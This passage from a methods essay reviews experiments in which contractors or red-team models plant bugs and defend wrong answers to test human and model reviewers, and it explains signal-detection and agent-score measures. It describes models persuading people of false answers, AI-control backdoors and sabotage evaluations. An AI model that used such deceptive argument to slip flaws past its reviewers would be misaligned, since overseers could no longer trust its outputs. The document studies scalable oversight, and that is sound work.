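*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) added a screening step. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers gave them access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. They replaced the critic with a newer one twice while collecting the bugs, so the bugs are not all tailored to the weaknesses of a single model.

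A bug can easily pass a test that requires the critic to miss it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches the bug with probability c on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − c³. If the test required the critic to miss it all three times, the bug would pass with probability (1 − c)³.

| Critic's chance of catching the bug per attempt | Survives if one miss is enough | Survives if three misses are required |
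|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 20% | 99% | 51% |

Suppose a contractor writes equal numbers of these three kinds of bug. Before screening, the critic catches 53% of them on a given attempt. It catches 41% of the bugs that survive the lenient rule and 26% of those that survive the strict rule. The lenient rule mostly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds, and it keeps 71% of the contractor's bugs, while the strict rule keeps only 21%. People's time is expensive, so an experimenter who has people plant the bugs may prefer the lenient rule.

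Human reviewers found these bugs hard to catch. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent around 50 minutes on a program, which they could run. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a critic trained for the purpose, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the human reviews were brief, then because the reviewers lacked some relevant knowledge (of particular programming libraries, for instance), and only after that because the bugs were difficult. Both models belong to the GPT-4 generation. Repeating the screening now would require a current critic, since the tools that reviewers use today might easily catch bugs that a model from 2024 missed.

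McAleese and colleagues also compared the inserted bugs with bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a contractor had caught during routine rating. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. This comparison can't show that planted flaws are harder to catch than natural errors in general because, as the researchers point out, the sample includes only natural bugs that somebody had already caught. It leaves out the natural errors that no one noticed, which an experimenter would most like to compare with planted flaws.

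Another of their results shows that such errors exist. They ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not programs. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers similarly poorly. Raters working without criticisms therefore miss many serious natural errors, and some of these may be as hard to catch as any the contractors planted.

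### Defects that passed the available checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work and studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills dealt with them. In each of six short tasks, the agent wrote a function, and the participant could read, run or edit it, or question the agent about it. The function had to pass automatic checks before the participant could move on. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a defect that made the checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

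Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. In four more cases, they recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it survived, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. They spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8.

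Because the researchers knew what was wrong with each program, they could trace how far each review got.

| Stage of the review | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two successful fixes did not involve a targeted test. Most of the failures happened early, when participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. But in five cases, the participant had the evidence on screen and misread it. An experimenter who knew only that a program was wrong somewhere could not have told these kinds of failure apart.

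The automatic checks count as a judge, and every silent defect passed them. But the researchers designed the defects, the tasks and the checks, so passing them is weak evidence that a defect is convincing. The results by task confirm this. In one task, the program had to add up gym members' charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds. Participants fixed it in 75% of cases. In another, the program had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, and the defect made it also merge classes that merely followed one another. Only one participant in 12 fixed it. The researchers had not seen differences this large when they piloted the tasks. The overall figure of 39% therefore applies only to these six defects.

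Participants also learned to expect defects. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing how their first solutions had done, 51% in the last three. One said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Four of the six programs had a defect, far more than most people would expect in routine work, so the later rate in particular may overstate how many defects reviewers would fix when they aren't looking for planted errors.

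### Models that defend wrong answers

A model can also create the flaw by arguing for an answer that the experimenter knows is wrong, as in the debate experiments that used best-of-16 selection. This takes much less human labour than editing outputs by hand.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B as the red-team model. The model wrote explanations of two to five sentences for right and wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The researchers varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. A model judge rated how trustworthy each explanation would seem to a reader, and the researchers removed the lowest-rated ones after a manual review. The remaining explanations for wrong answers are only weakly optimized for approval, because the researchers removed the least convincing ones but did not search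 for the most convincing.

Each of the 205 reviewers rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of which were wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the explanation as the reason for their rating about 65% of the time. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the explanation can't tell when the answer is wrong.

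However, the comparison probably leaves out many of the people who noticed the error, so it is less alarming than it looks. Someone who knew the right answer would tend to cite their own knowledge as the reason for a low rating. Ratings based on prior knowledge averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Participants also never had to accept or reject an answer, so the ratings don't yield a false approval rate.

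In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants could question the model. They first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability and got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The model's instructions assigned it a right or wrong answer to argue for and allowed it to state falsehoods. No judge screened its arguments.

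The first experiment had 123 participants, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's original answer, on a question the participant had felt unsure about. Participants adopted the model's answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, which is not a significant difference. The researchers estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, because they had so little confidence in their original answer.

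Seeing the model fail repeatedly gave participants limited protection. Those who had watched it argue for the wrong answer four times in a row still adopted its fifth answer 61% of the time. In later experiments without feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. The participants weren't checking very hard, since conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. But the researchers had warned them that the model might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

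Jones and colleagues also cite an earlier Anthropic paper, *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), as evidence that models can sabotage people's business decisions. These decisions resemble a planner's work more than quiz questions do, but they rarely have a known correct answer. An experimenter who uses them therefore has to construct each case so that one option is definitely worse.

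AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. In this field, a red-team model writes work containing a backdoor, and the overseers try to catch it.

Models can also do the reviewing. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and instructed it to defend a wrong answer to each. The reviewer was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could challenge the defence for up to 12 rounds and wasn't told about the instruction. It accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6.1%. In a second test, they also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.307).

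These low rates could mean that Haiku is a good reviewer or that Sonnet is bad at defending wrong answers. As a rough comparison, when Sonnet answered the same 198 questions in good faith, it initially got 47 wrong, and Haiku accepted seven of those answers unchanged, or 15%. Seven cases are too few to establish a difference, and natural errors occur mostly on harder questions, where a reviewer is also more likely to fail. On questions from the more difficult Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong answers, or 32%. A deliberately misleading answer is therefore not necessarily harder to catch than an honest mistake on a question that the reviewer can't answer either.

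An experimenter could screen stimuli for human participants by keeping only the defences that Haiku accepts. Haiku accepted 30 of 396 defences across both tests, so each stimulus would take about 13 attempts.

The studies differ in who planted the flaws, in what kind of screening they used, and in whether people did the reviewing:

| Study | Planter | Screening before review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
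| Saunders and colleagues | Contractors | None | People |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors | A critic model | People and critic models |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | The researchers | Automatic checks | People |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | A model judge | People |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | None | People |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | A model |

### What the experimenter gains

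The main advantage of planting a flaw is that the experimenter knows what it is and, in an edited output, where it is. When Saunders and colleagues gave reviewers a model's criticisms, the reviewers reported more faults, but some of the new ones might have been false alarms that reviewers accepted because of the criticisms. Checking whether reviewers found the intended flaw resolved this doubt, because that flaw was certainly there. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a specific bug to look for. Knowing the flaw also lets an experimenter tell whether a reviewer rejected an output for the right reason or on a hunch.

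Planting also lets experimenters make each flaw as harmful as the experiment requires. This is hard to do by selecting from natural errors, because the most convincing error in a sample may be trivial. Most answers from a good model contain no serious error, so collecting enough severe ones would mean labelling a very large number of outputs. Experimenters can also plant flaws of different subtlety in copies of the same output, which keeps the topic and length constant.

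Planted flaws can also represent an adversary. If the worry is that a planner might deliberately slip something harmful past its reviewers, natural errors are the wrong test, because no one chose them with the reviewers in mind. Reviewers have to judge an output without knowing the intent behind it, and may not notice the difference between a deliberate flaw and a natural error. After conversations in which the model was consistently wrong, participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues gave similar ratings to the idea that the model had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and the idea that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

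### Where planting falls short

People can only plant flaws that they think of. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted, and it learned to leave out many types of error that the contractors rarely planted. As a result, before the researchers added a search procedure to lengthen its critiques, it did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. A test made from the same bugs would have hidden this weakness. Human reviewers could have a similar weakness, and a high catch rate on planted flaws would not reveal it.

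Planters may also favour flaws that are easy to describe and confined to one place, because they have to write each one down. McAleese and colleagues used short programs, and they note that they did not study complex bugs, which in real software can be spread over many lines and hard to explain. An experimenter can widen the range of flaws by first listing real failures and then assigning each planter a type from the list, although this still leaves out failures that nobody has recorded.

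Editing can leave traces, such as a line in a different style from the code around it, and reviewers could learn to recognize these just as they could a sneaky prover's style. To check for obvious traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered programs from sound ones. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. Larger models did better, but they may have done so by finding the bug itself rather than signs of editing. A bug that fools a classifier isn't necessarily hard to find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

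A simple safeguard is to have the planter make harmless edits to the correct outputs too, like the reversed sort at the start of this section, so that signs of editing no longer indicate a flaw. Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by having the same contractor write both the honest and the misleading summary, without editing a model's text.

Red-team models may refuse the role or play it badly. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 that participants had consented to temporary deception and would learn the truth afterwards, but it still had trouble defending some wrong answers coherently. The consultants in the debate experiments sometimes conceded. Training can make a model better at the role, as it did for the sneaky prover.

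A red-team model that performs poorly makes reviewers look better than they are, and so does careless counting. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, four of the 396 runs ended because Sonnet failed three times to produce a reply in the required format, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Four runs hardly affect the result. But if a red-team model refused a third of its assignments and the experimenter counted every refusal as a catch, the false approval rate would fall by a third even though the reviewer had caught no more flaws.

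## Checking the stimuli on human reviewers

A judge's score is only a prediction of what people will accept. An error may score well because of a quirk of the judge, and reviewers may spot it at once. So before using optimized errors as stimuli, the experimenter should show that people catch them less often than unselected errors.

### The matched comparison

For each task, the experimenter prepares three outputs: a correct one, a wrong one picked at random, and the wrong one that the judge ranked highest. If the optimized errors come from training a model, the random error comes from the same model before training. Each reviewer sees only one version of any task, and the experimenter rotates the versions so that each is reviewed equally often. Reviewers see correct and wrong outputs in random order, without labels.

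Using the same tasks keeps difficulty equal, and Wen and colleagues compared only questions that both of their models got wrong for the same reason. To check severity separately, people who know what is wrong with each output can rate how much harm the error would do, and the experimenter can drop tasks where the two errors differ greatly. Without this check, a judge that favours trivial errors would lead to errors that reviewers often approve but that do little harm.

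If the judge prefers long outputs, the selected errors may be harder to catch only because there is more to read. Matching the outputs' lengths shows whether anything else makes the errors harder to catch. But a real system optimized for approval could write at length, so matching removes part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It makes sense to report results both with and without matching.

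The check needs reviewers who did not help select the stimuli, because luck would otherwise inflate the measured approval rate. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of approving any error in a pool. The experimenter shows each error to three people and keeps the errors that at least two approve. On average, the original reviewers will have approved the kept errors 71% of the time, but new reviewers will approve them 30% of the time.

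### Telling errors apart and being ready to approve

Suppose one group of reviewers sees unselected errors and another sees optimized ones, each mixed with correct outputs, and the false approval rate is 35% in the first group and 55% in the second. The optimized errors may look more like correct work, or the second group may have been more willing to approve any output, perhaps because the first few made a good impression. We can't distinguish these explanations from the false approval rate alone.

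Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates them by also counting how often reviewers reject correct outputs. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the reviewer rejects it if the impression passes some bar. Impressions of correct outputs and of errors form two bell curves, usually assumed to be equally wide. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

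d′ = z(share of errors rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected).

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84.

Suppose reviewers reject 20% of correct outputs and 65% of unselected errors. Their d′ is then 0.39 + 0.84 = 1.23. If they reject only 45% of optimized errors, d′ falls to −0.13 + 0.84, or about 0.72. For comparison, the last row of the table shows reviewers who have the same sensitivity to unselected errors but approve more readily.

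| Errors and reviewers | Correct outputs rejected | Errors rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected errors | 20% | 65% | 1.23 |
| Optimized errors | 20% | 45% | 0.72 |
| Unselected errors, readier reviewers | 9% | 45% | 1.23 |

The last two rows have the same false approval rate, 55%, but the reviewers who approve more readily also reject fewer correct outputs. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses the same pattern to diagnose language models that apply a user's preferences too often. A rise in both correct and mistaken uses suggests that the model has a lower threshold for applying preferences, while a rise in mistaken uses and a fall in correct ones suggests that it has lost sensitivity to when they apply.

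These d′ values mean that these reviewers, if shown a correct output and a flawed one, would identify the flawed output 81% of the time with unselected errors and 69% of the time with optimized errors.

When the same reviewers see both kinds of error in one mixed series, the share of correct outputs they reject cancels out of the difference in d′. That difference is 0.39 − (−0.13), or about 0.51. The reviewers can't apply a more lenient standard to the optimized errors unless they can tell which errors are optimized. The series still needs correct outputs, because otherwise reviewers could reject everything and never make a mistake.

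Optimization might also make correct outputs more appealing. To find out, the experimenter can add a fourth version of each task, the judge's favourite among the correct outputs. If reviewers reject 20% of ordinary correct outputs but only 9% of these favourites, they can tell correct optimized outputs from flawed ones as well as they could with ordinary outputs. They could then avoid the extra false approvals by rejecting outputs on less suspicion. If they reject the favourites as often as ordinary correct outputs, the same change would make them reject more than 20% of correct outputs.

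The calculation depends on assumptions, some of which the experimenter can test by asking reviewers how confident they are instead of asking for a plain verdict. Confidence ratings show how well reviewers rank errors below correct outputs at every possible bar. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize text written by AI, computes d′ from such rankings. As a further check, its experimenters told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI, which should move the bar without changing d′. However, a change meant to move only the bar can also affect sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that raising the randomness of three language models' answers changed both.

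A perfect score needs a correction because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 20 rejections out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, which gives a z of 1.98.

With 100 independent judgements of each kind of error, the difference of 0.51 would have a standard error of about 0.18, which is small enough to detect it. But verdicts on the same output are not independent. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, question difficulty varied about three times as much as participants' ability (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in the log-odds they gave the correct answer). An experimenter with a fixed budget would therefore usually gain more from adding tasks than from adding reviewers.

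### How selection collects mislabelled outputs

Reference labels are sometimes wrong, and selecting outputs for approval raises the share that are mislabelled. Suppose 5% of the outputs labelled wrong are actually right, and a judge approves 80% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Among 1,000 outputs labelled wrong, 50 are right, and the judge approves 40 of them. It also approves 190 of the 950 that are actually wrong. So 40 of the 230 approved outputs, or about 17%, are mislabelled.

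In general, if e is the share of mislabelled outputs, a the approval rate for right outputs and b the approval rate for wrong ones, the mislabelled share of the approved set is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

The formula is simpler in odds. Approval multiplies the odds that an output is mislabelled by a/b, which is 4 here, so they rise from 1:19 to 4:19. If human reviewers then approve right and wrong outputs at the same rates as the judge, independently of it, the odds rise to 16:19 among the outputs that both approved. Nearly half of these "errors" would be correct answers.

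Mislabelling can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose reviewers approve 20% of real errors whether or not the judge selected them. The measured false approval rate would still be 23% for unselected outputs and 30% for selected ones, only because the selected outputs include more correct answers mislabelled as errors.

Best-of-N concentrates the labelling mistakes further. Suppose the judge's scores follow two equally wide normal curves that match the approval rates above, and each output has an independent 5% chance of being mislabelled. The winner of 16 is then mislabelled about 32% of the time, so an experimenter should check labels again after selection. The same people should check both the winners and the random picks, without knowing which outputs the judge chose. Checking only the winners would leave correct answers among the random picks, which would make the unselected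 errors look harder to catch than they are.

### Reliable labels for long reasoning

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work such checks take when the output is a long argument. Its five sets of solutions cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. Experts marked which solutions were flawed and, in most of the sets, what was wrong with them.

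For the medical set, Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose exam questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so the model disagreed with the answer key on 255 of the 319 questions. Two clinicians then answered each question after seeing the model's answer but not the key. They could search online and took a median of 29 minutes per question, or about 300 hours in total at that pace. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. These questions may just be very hard, or British and American practice may differ, since the exam was American and most of the clinicians were based in Britain. But some of the keys may also be wrong, and choosing questions on which a good model disagrees with the key would make such errors more common in the set. The researchers marked all 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222.

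For law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts judged every sentence of each argument. Some looked things up or asked colleagues. Of 4,843 sentences, 890 (18%) were labelled "ambiguous" because only one expert objected. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the borderline claims that a skilful deception might rely on. Experimenters who discard disputed items should report how many they discarded.

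Labels based only on the final answer, like those used in the sneaky prover's training, would also have missed many faulty arguments. The researchers had GPT-4 explain why programs were correct or faulty, and programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 explanations that reached the right verdict. In the mathematics set, four solutions still ended with the right answer after a model had inserted an error.

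Programs are easier to check because tests can confirm a bug, but people still had to settle some cases. The two programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label on 32 problems, and a university lecturer in computer science decided those. The researchers dropped two other problems because the result depended on the version of Python.

The flawed programs are also nearly ready to use as stimuli, because the researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice. For the science set, experts, most of them with doctorates, edited wrong solutions until a non-expert with internet access might plausibly believe them. In 19 cases, the researchers changed the answer options, most often because the expert couldn't make a good deceptive argument for any existing option. Neither procedure measures how often people miss the flaws.

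In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues compared reviewers' ability to notice that an output was flawed with their ability to describe the flaw. Programmers who reviewed explanations of code were good at separating sound ones from faulty ones, but their account of the flaw matched the reference expert's in only 60% of cases. For the medical answers, a single clinician's account matched in 34% of cases, compared with 80% for the best model. Some of the mismatches reflect real disagreement between experts, and a language model was used to judge whether two descriptions matched. Still, an experimenter who records only rejections will count some lucky guesses as catches, so it helps to ask reviewers for their reasons as well.

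### What reviewers believe about the model

People who review a strong system usually know it is mostly right. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which participants learned that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The same researcher led these experiments and *FindTheFlaws*.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and revised the probability. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final verdict. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

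Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. The lists of suggestions didn't help. Experts who examined the lists for the wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in the right direction.

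The average score was 74% without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have done slightly better. When most outputs are correct, a reviewer can get a respectable overall score without catching any errors, which is a reason to report results for wrong outputs separately.

A reanalysis in the same study suggests that something similar affected the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one, and participants who sent no messages did best. Participants may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't, which works well unless the model is wrong about something the reviewer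 doesn't know. The story questions showed no such pattern.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from the participants' belief in the model, because they all received the same description of its accuracy. Another ten people did the task with web search alone. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answers may have drawn people towards the model's own level of accuracy, but the researchers recruited these ten separately, so other differences could explain the result. A direct test would show reviewers the same outputs but randomly vary the description they get of the model's accuracy.

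In the smaller experiment, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them less likely to adopt the model's own answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Always showing arguments for both sides may therefore make optimized errors look easier to catch than they would be without those arguments.

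The same experiment illustrates a risk of letting reviewers talk to a live model. The researchers had recorded the model's answer to each question in advance. In 72 cases, participants got a question right although the recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation and never clearly taken it back. The model no longer made the error in those conversations, so the participants had not caught it. Fixed outputs avoid this problem, but an experimenter who uses a live model has to read the transcripts to find such cases.

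### Time limits, warnings and the share of errors

A short time limit probably raises false approvals, though how much may depend on the kind of error. A reviewer can miss an invented quotation in three minutes but catch it in thirty, and may miss a subtle mistake in reasoning in either case. More time may not help, since people who research a wrong answer can become more confident in it. In the second wave of the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants earned $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer than 20 minutes. Few did, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Several conditions changed between the waves, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. An experimenter can isolate it by randomly assigning two time limits and comparing the gap between optimized and unselected errors under each.

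Warnings can change how people review without anyone noticing, and the labelling of the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* is an accidental example. After the first 149 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set, getting only 20% right according to the answer key. One clinician reviewed every question. After the warning, this clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians divided the questions among themselves, and their agreement rates stayed almost the same. Even after the warning, the first clinician and the group each agreed with the model on more than half of the questions.

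Because the warning came at a fixed point, practice or a change in the questions could also explain the first clinician's results. It's also unclear whether this clinician got better at spotting errors or just became more distrustful, since general distrust also improves accuracy when a model is usually wrong. Correct outputs would distinguish the two, as they did in the signal-detection example, but this set contained few.

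An obvious error can make reviewers more alert to the next one. In the experiment on silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, some of the agent's programs failed visibly. When a silent defect came directly after such a failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct program came in between, they fixed the defect in only one of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that vigilance fades quickly. The experimenter should randomize the order of the outputs and check that optimized errors don't follow obvious ones more often than unselected errors do.

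The share of errors in the series also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people searching for target items missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms as the targets became more common.

Signal detection theory explains why even an ideal reviewer would behave this way. If a share p of the outputs is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best bar lies

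d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

standard deviations above the average impression of a correct output. With d′ = 1.23, an ideal reviewer would approve 27% of errors when half of the outputs are wrong and 88% when only a tenth are. Sensitivity is the same in both cases, but it pays to give the benefit of the doubt when errors are rare. Real reviewers need not shift their bar this far, especially if nobody tells them the share.

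The share of outputs that are wrong also affects how large the effect of optimization appears. If reviewers set their approval bar for a series in which half the outputs are wrong, they would approve 46% of the selected errors (d′ = 0.72) and 27% of the unselected ones, a difference of 19 percentage points. If they set it for a series in which one output in ten is wrong, they would approve 95% and 88%, a difference of seven points. An experimenter who compares raw rates across experiments could mistake this for a change in how deceptive the errors are.

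Most experiments include many more errors than reviewers would see in practice, because each wrong output provides data. The false approval rates they report are therefore probably lower than those in routine work. A majority vote among several reviewers doesn't solve this. In the experiments with rare targets, it reduced mistakes in most conditions, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. If each of five independent reviewers misses an error with probability 60%, the majority misses it 68% of the time.

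### Materials that didn't mislead

A check on people sometimes shows that the materials are unusable. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes such a case at New York University's alignment research group, which wanted to know whether debate between models would help people judge questions far beyond their abilities. The group asked people who couldn't program what a piece of code would return for a given input. The participants chose between two possible results with the help of either a consultancy or a debate, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

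Consultancy was also meant to show whether the design worked. If the models understood code and the reviewers didn't, a model arguing for the wrong result should have been able to fool them. But reviewers were right in all ten consultancies in the first pilot, which used easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, and in nine of ten in the second, which used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus. They were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot. Five people made all the judgements, so the sample is too small to compare debate with consultancy.

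The reviewers' comments explain the high scores. One reviewer solved the problem by working through the code step by step, without needing the argument. In another case, GPT-4 Turbo defended a wrong result by appealing to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning, which made it clear that the result was wrong. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy problems it sometimes switched to arguing for the right result. The models refused less often on harder problems, but those arguing for the right result also made more mistakes. Both models are from the GPT-4 generation, and newer models may argue for wrong answers more competently if they agree to do it.

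The postmortem's author concludes that the setting was invalid because the dishonest models weren't persuasive enough, and so doesn't count the result against debate. The models were better at programming than the reviewers but failed to exploit it. An experimenter can check for this problem with little effort by showing reviewers a few wrong outputs before the main study. Reviewers can also answer a few questions without any model, to measure how much they already know.

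The group considered training models against an automatic judge, which would have produced arguments optimized for approval. They noted that the judge would have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming, whereas a better model is more likely to get the answer right. The proxy rater for programs described earlier avoids this problem by following a simple rule about how people test code, but no equally simple rule is known for how a layperson responds to an argument.

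### What truth earns and what deception earns

So far, the measures describe reviewers. One can also ask what a review process rewards. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed the agent score difference for this purpose. For a question with two answers, let p_true be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it. Let p_false be the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The agent score difference is

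ln(p_true) − ln(p_false).

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. A positive difference means a model trained to convince the judge would do better by telling the truth. The two probabilities needn't add to 1, because they come from separate situations.

Sudhir and colleagues argue that accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose the judge always believes the answer the model picks. On a sample of school mathematics problems, a model of the time picked the right answer over 90% of the time, so the process would be that accurate even though the judge checked nothing. Its agent score difference would be zero, because a lie would score as well as the truth.

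In practice, the researchers prefer a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero. For two-choice questions, their formula gives twice the difference between the probabilities, which is 0.4 in this example.

Applied to the signal-detection example, with approval rates in place of probabilities, the measure gives different information from d′.

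| Errors and reviewers | Correct outputs approved | Errors approved | d′ | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected errors | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| Optimized errors | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Unselected errors, readier reviewers | 91% | 55% | 1.23 | 0.51 |

If reviewers approve more readily but their sensitivity stays the same, the agent score difference still falls, because the approval rate rises more for errors than for correct outputs. That is a real loss for a developer who plans to train on these verdicts. An experimenter who wants to know whether the optimized errors are harder to recognize should use d′, which measures sensitivity.

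Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Debate had the highest agent score difference. Consultancy, in which the judge could question a single model, did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers suggest that the exchange gave the model more opportunity to manipulate the judge. No people took part, and the models were much weaker than today's best.

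The measure also depends on how well the model can deceive. The researchers acknowledge that it assumes current models can act out dishonesty reasonably well when told to. In the second NYU pilot, reviewers gave the right result an average probability of 66% when the model argued for it, and the wrong result only 12.5% when the model argued for that. These averages give an agent score difference of about 1.7, which would suggest excellent oversight to someone who didn't know how unconvincingly the model had lied. Estimating p_false from the most convincing wrong outputs available makes it harder for weak deception to inflate the measure.

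## How well each kind of error stands in for a superhuman planner's flaws

How much we can learn about a superhuman planner from a measured catch rate depends on how closely the errors reviewers saw resemble the planner's. Nobody has any of the planner's errors to compare them with, so we have to infer what those errors might be like from how developers would probably build and use such a system.

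### What the planner's flaws might be like

Suppose the plan for the city's power grid relies on two backup lines, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.01%. But the lines cross the same flood plain, and only a flood would bring down either of them, so the true chance is 1%, a hundred times higher than the plan's figures suggest.

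Long training on approval could produce a flaw like this. If reviewers marked down plans with visible gaps but never checked for shared causes of failure, training would have removed the gaps but not the flood-plain flaw. The flaw may also depend on knowledge that reviewers lack, such as where the river ran a century ago. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an advanced system's arguments may even use concepts that people can't follow at all. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that a superhuman system would probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge, so an experiment that only withholds information from reviewers reproduces a small part of that advantage.

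Each step in the example looks correct by itself. Each line's failure rate is accurate, and multiplying the rates is right for independent events. A reader finds the mistake only by asking how the steps fit together. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in safety research. Ten papers may each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, but if they all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

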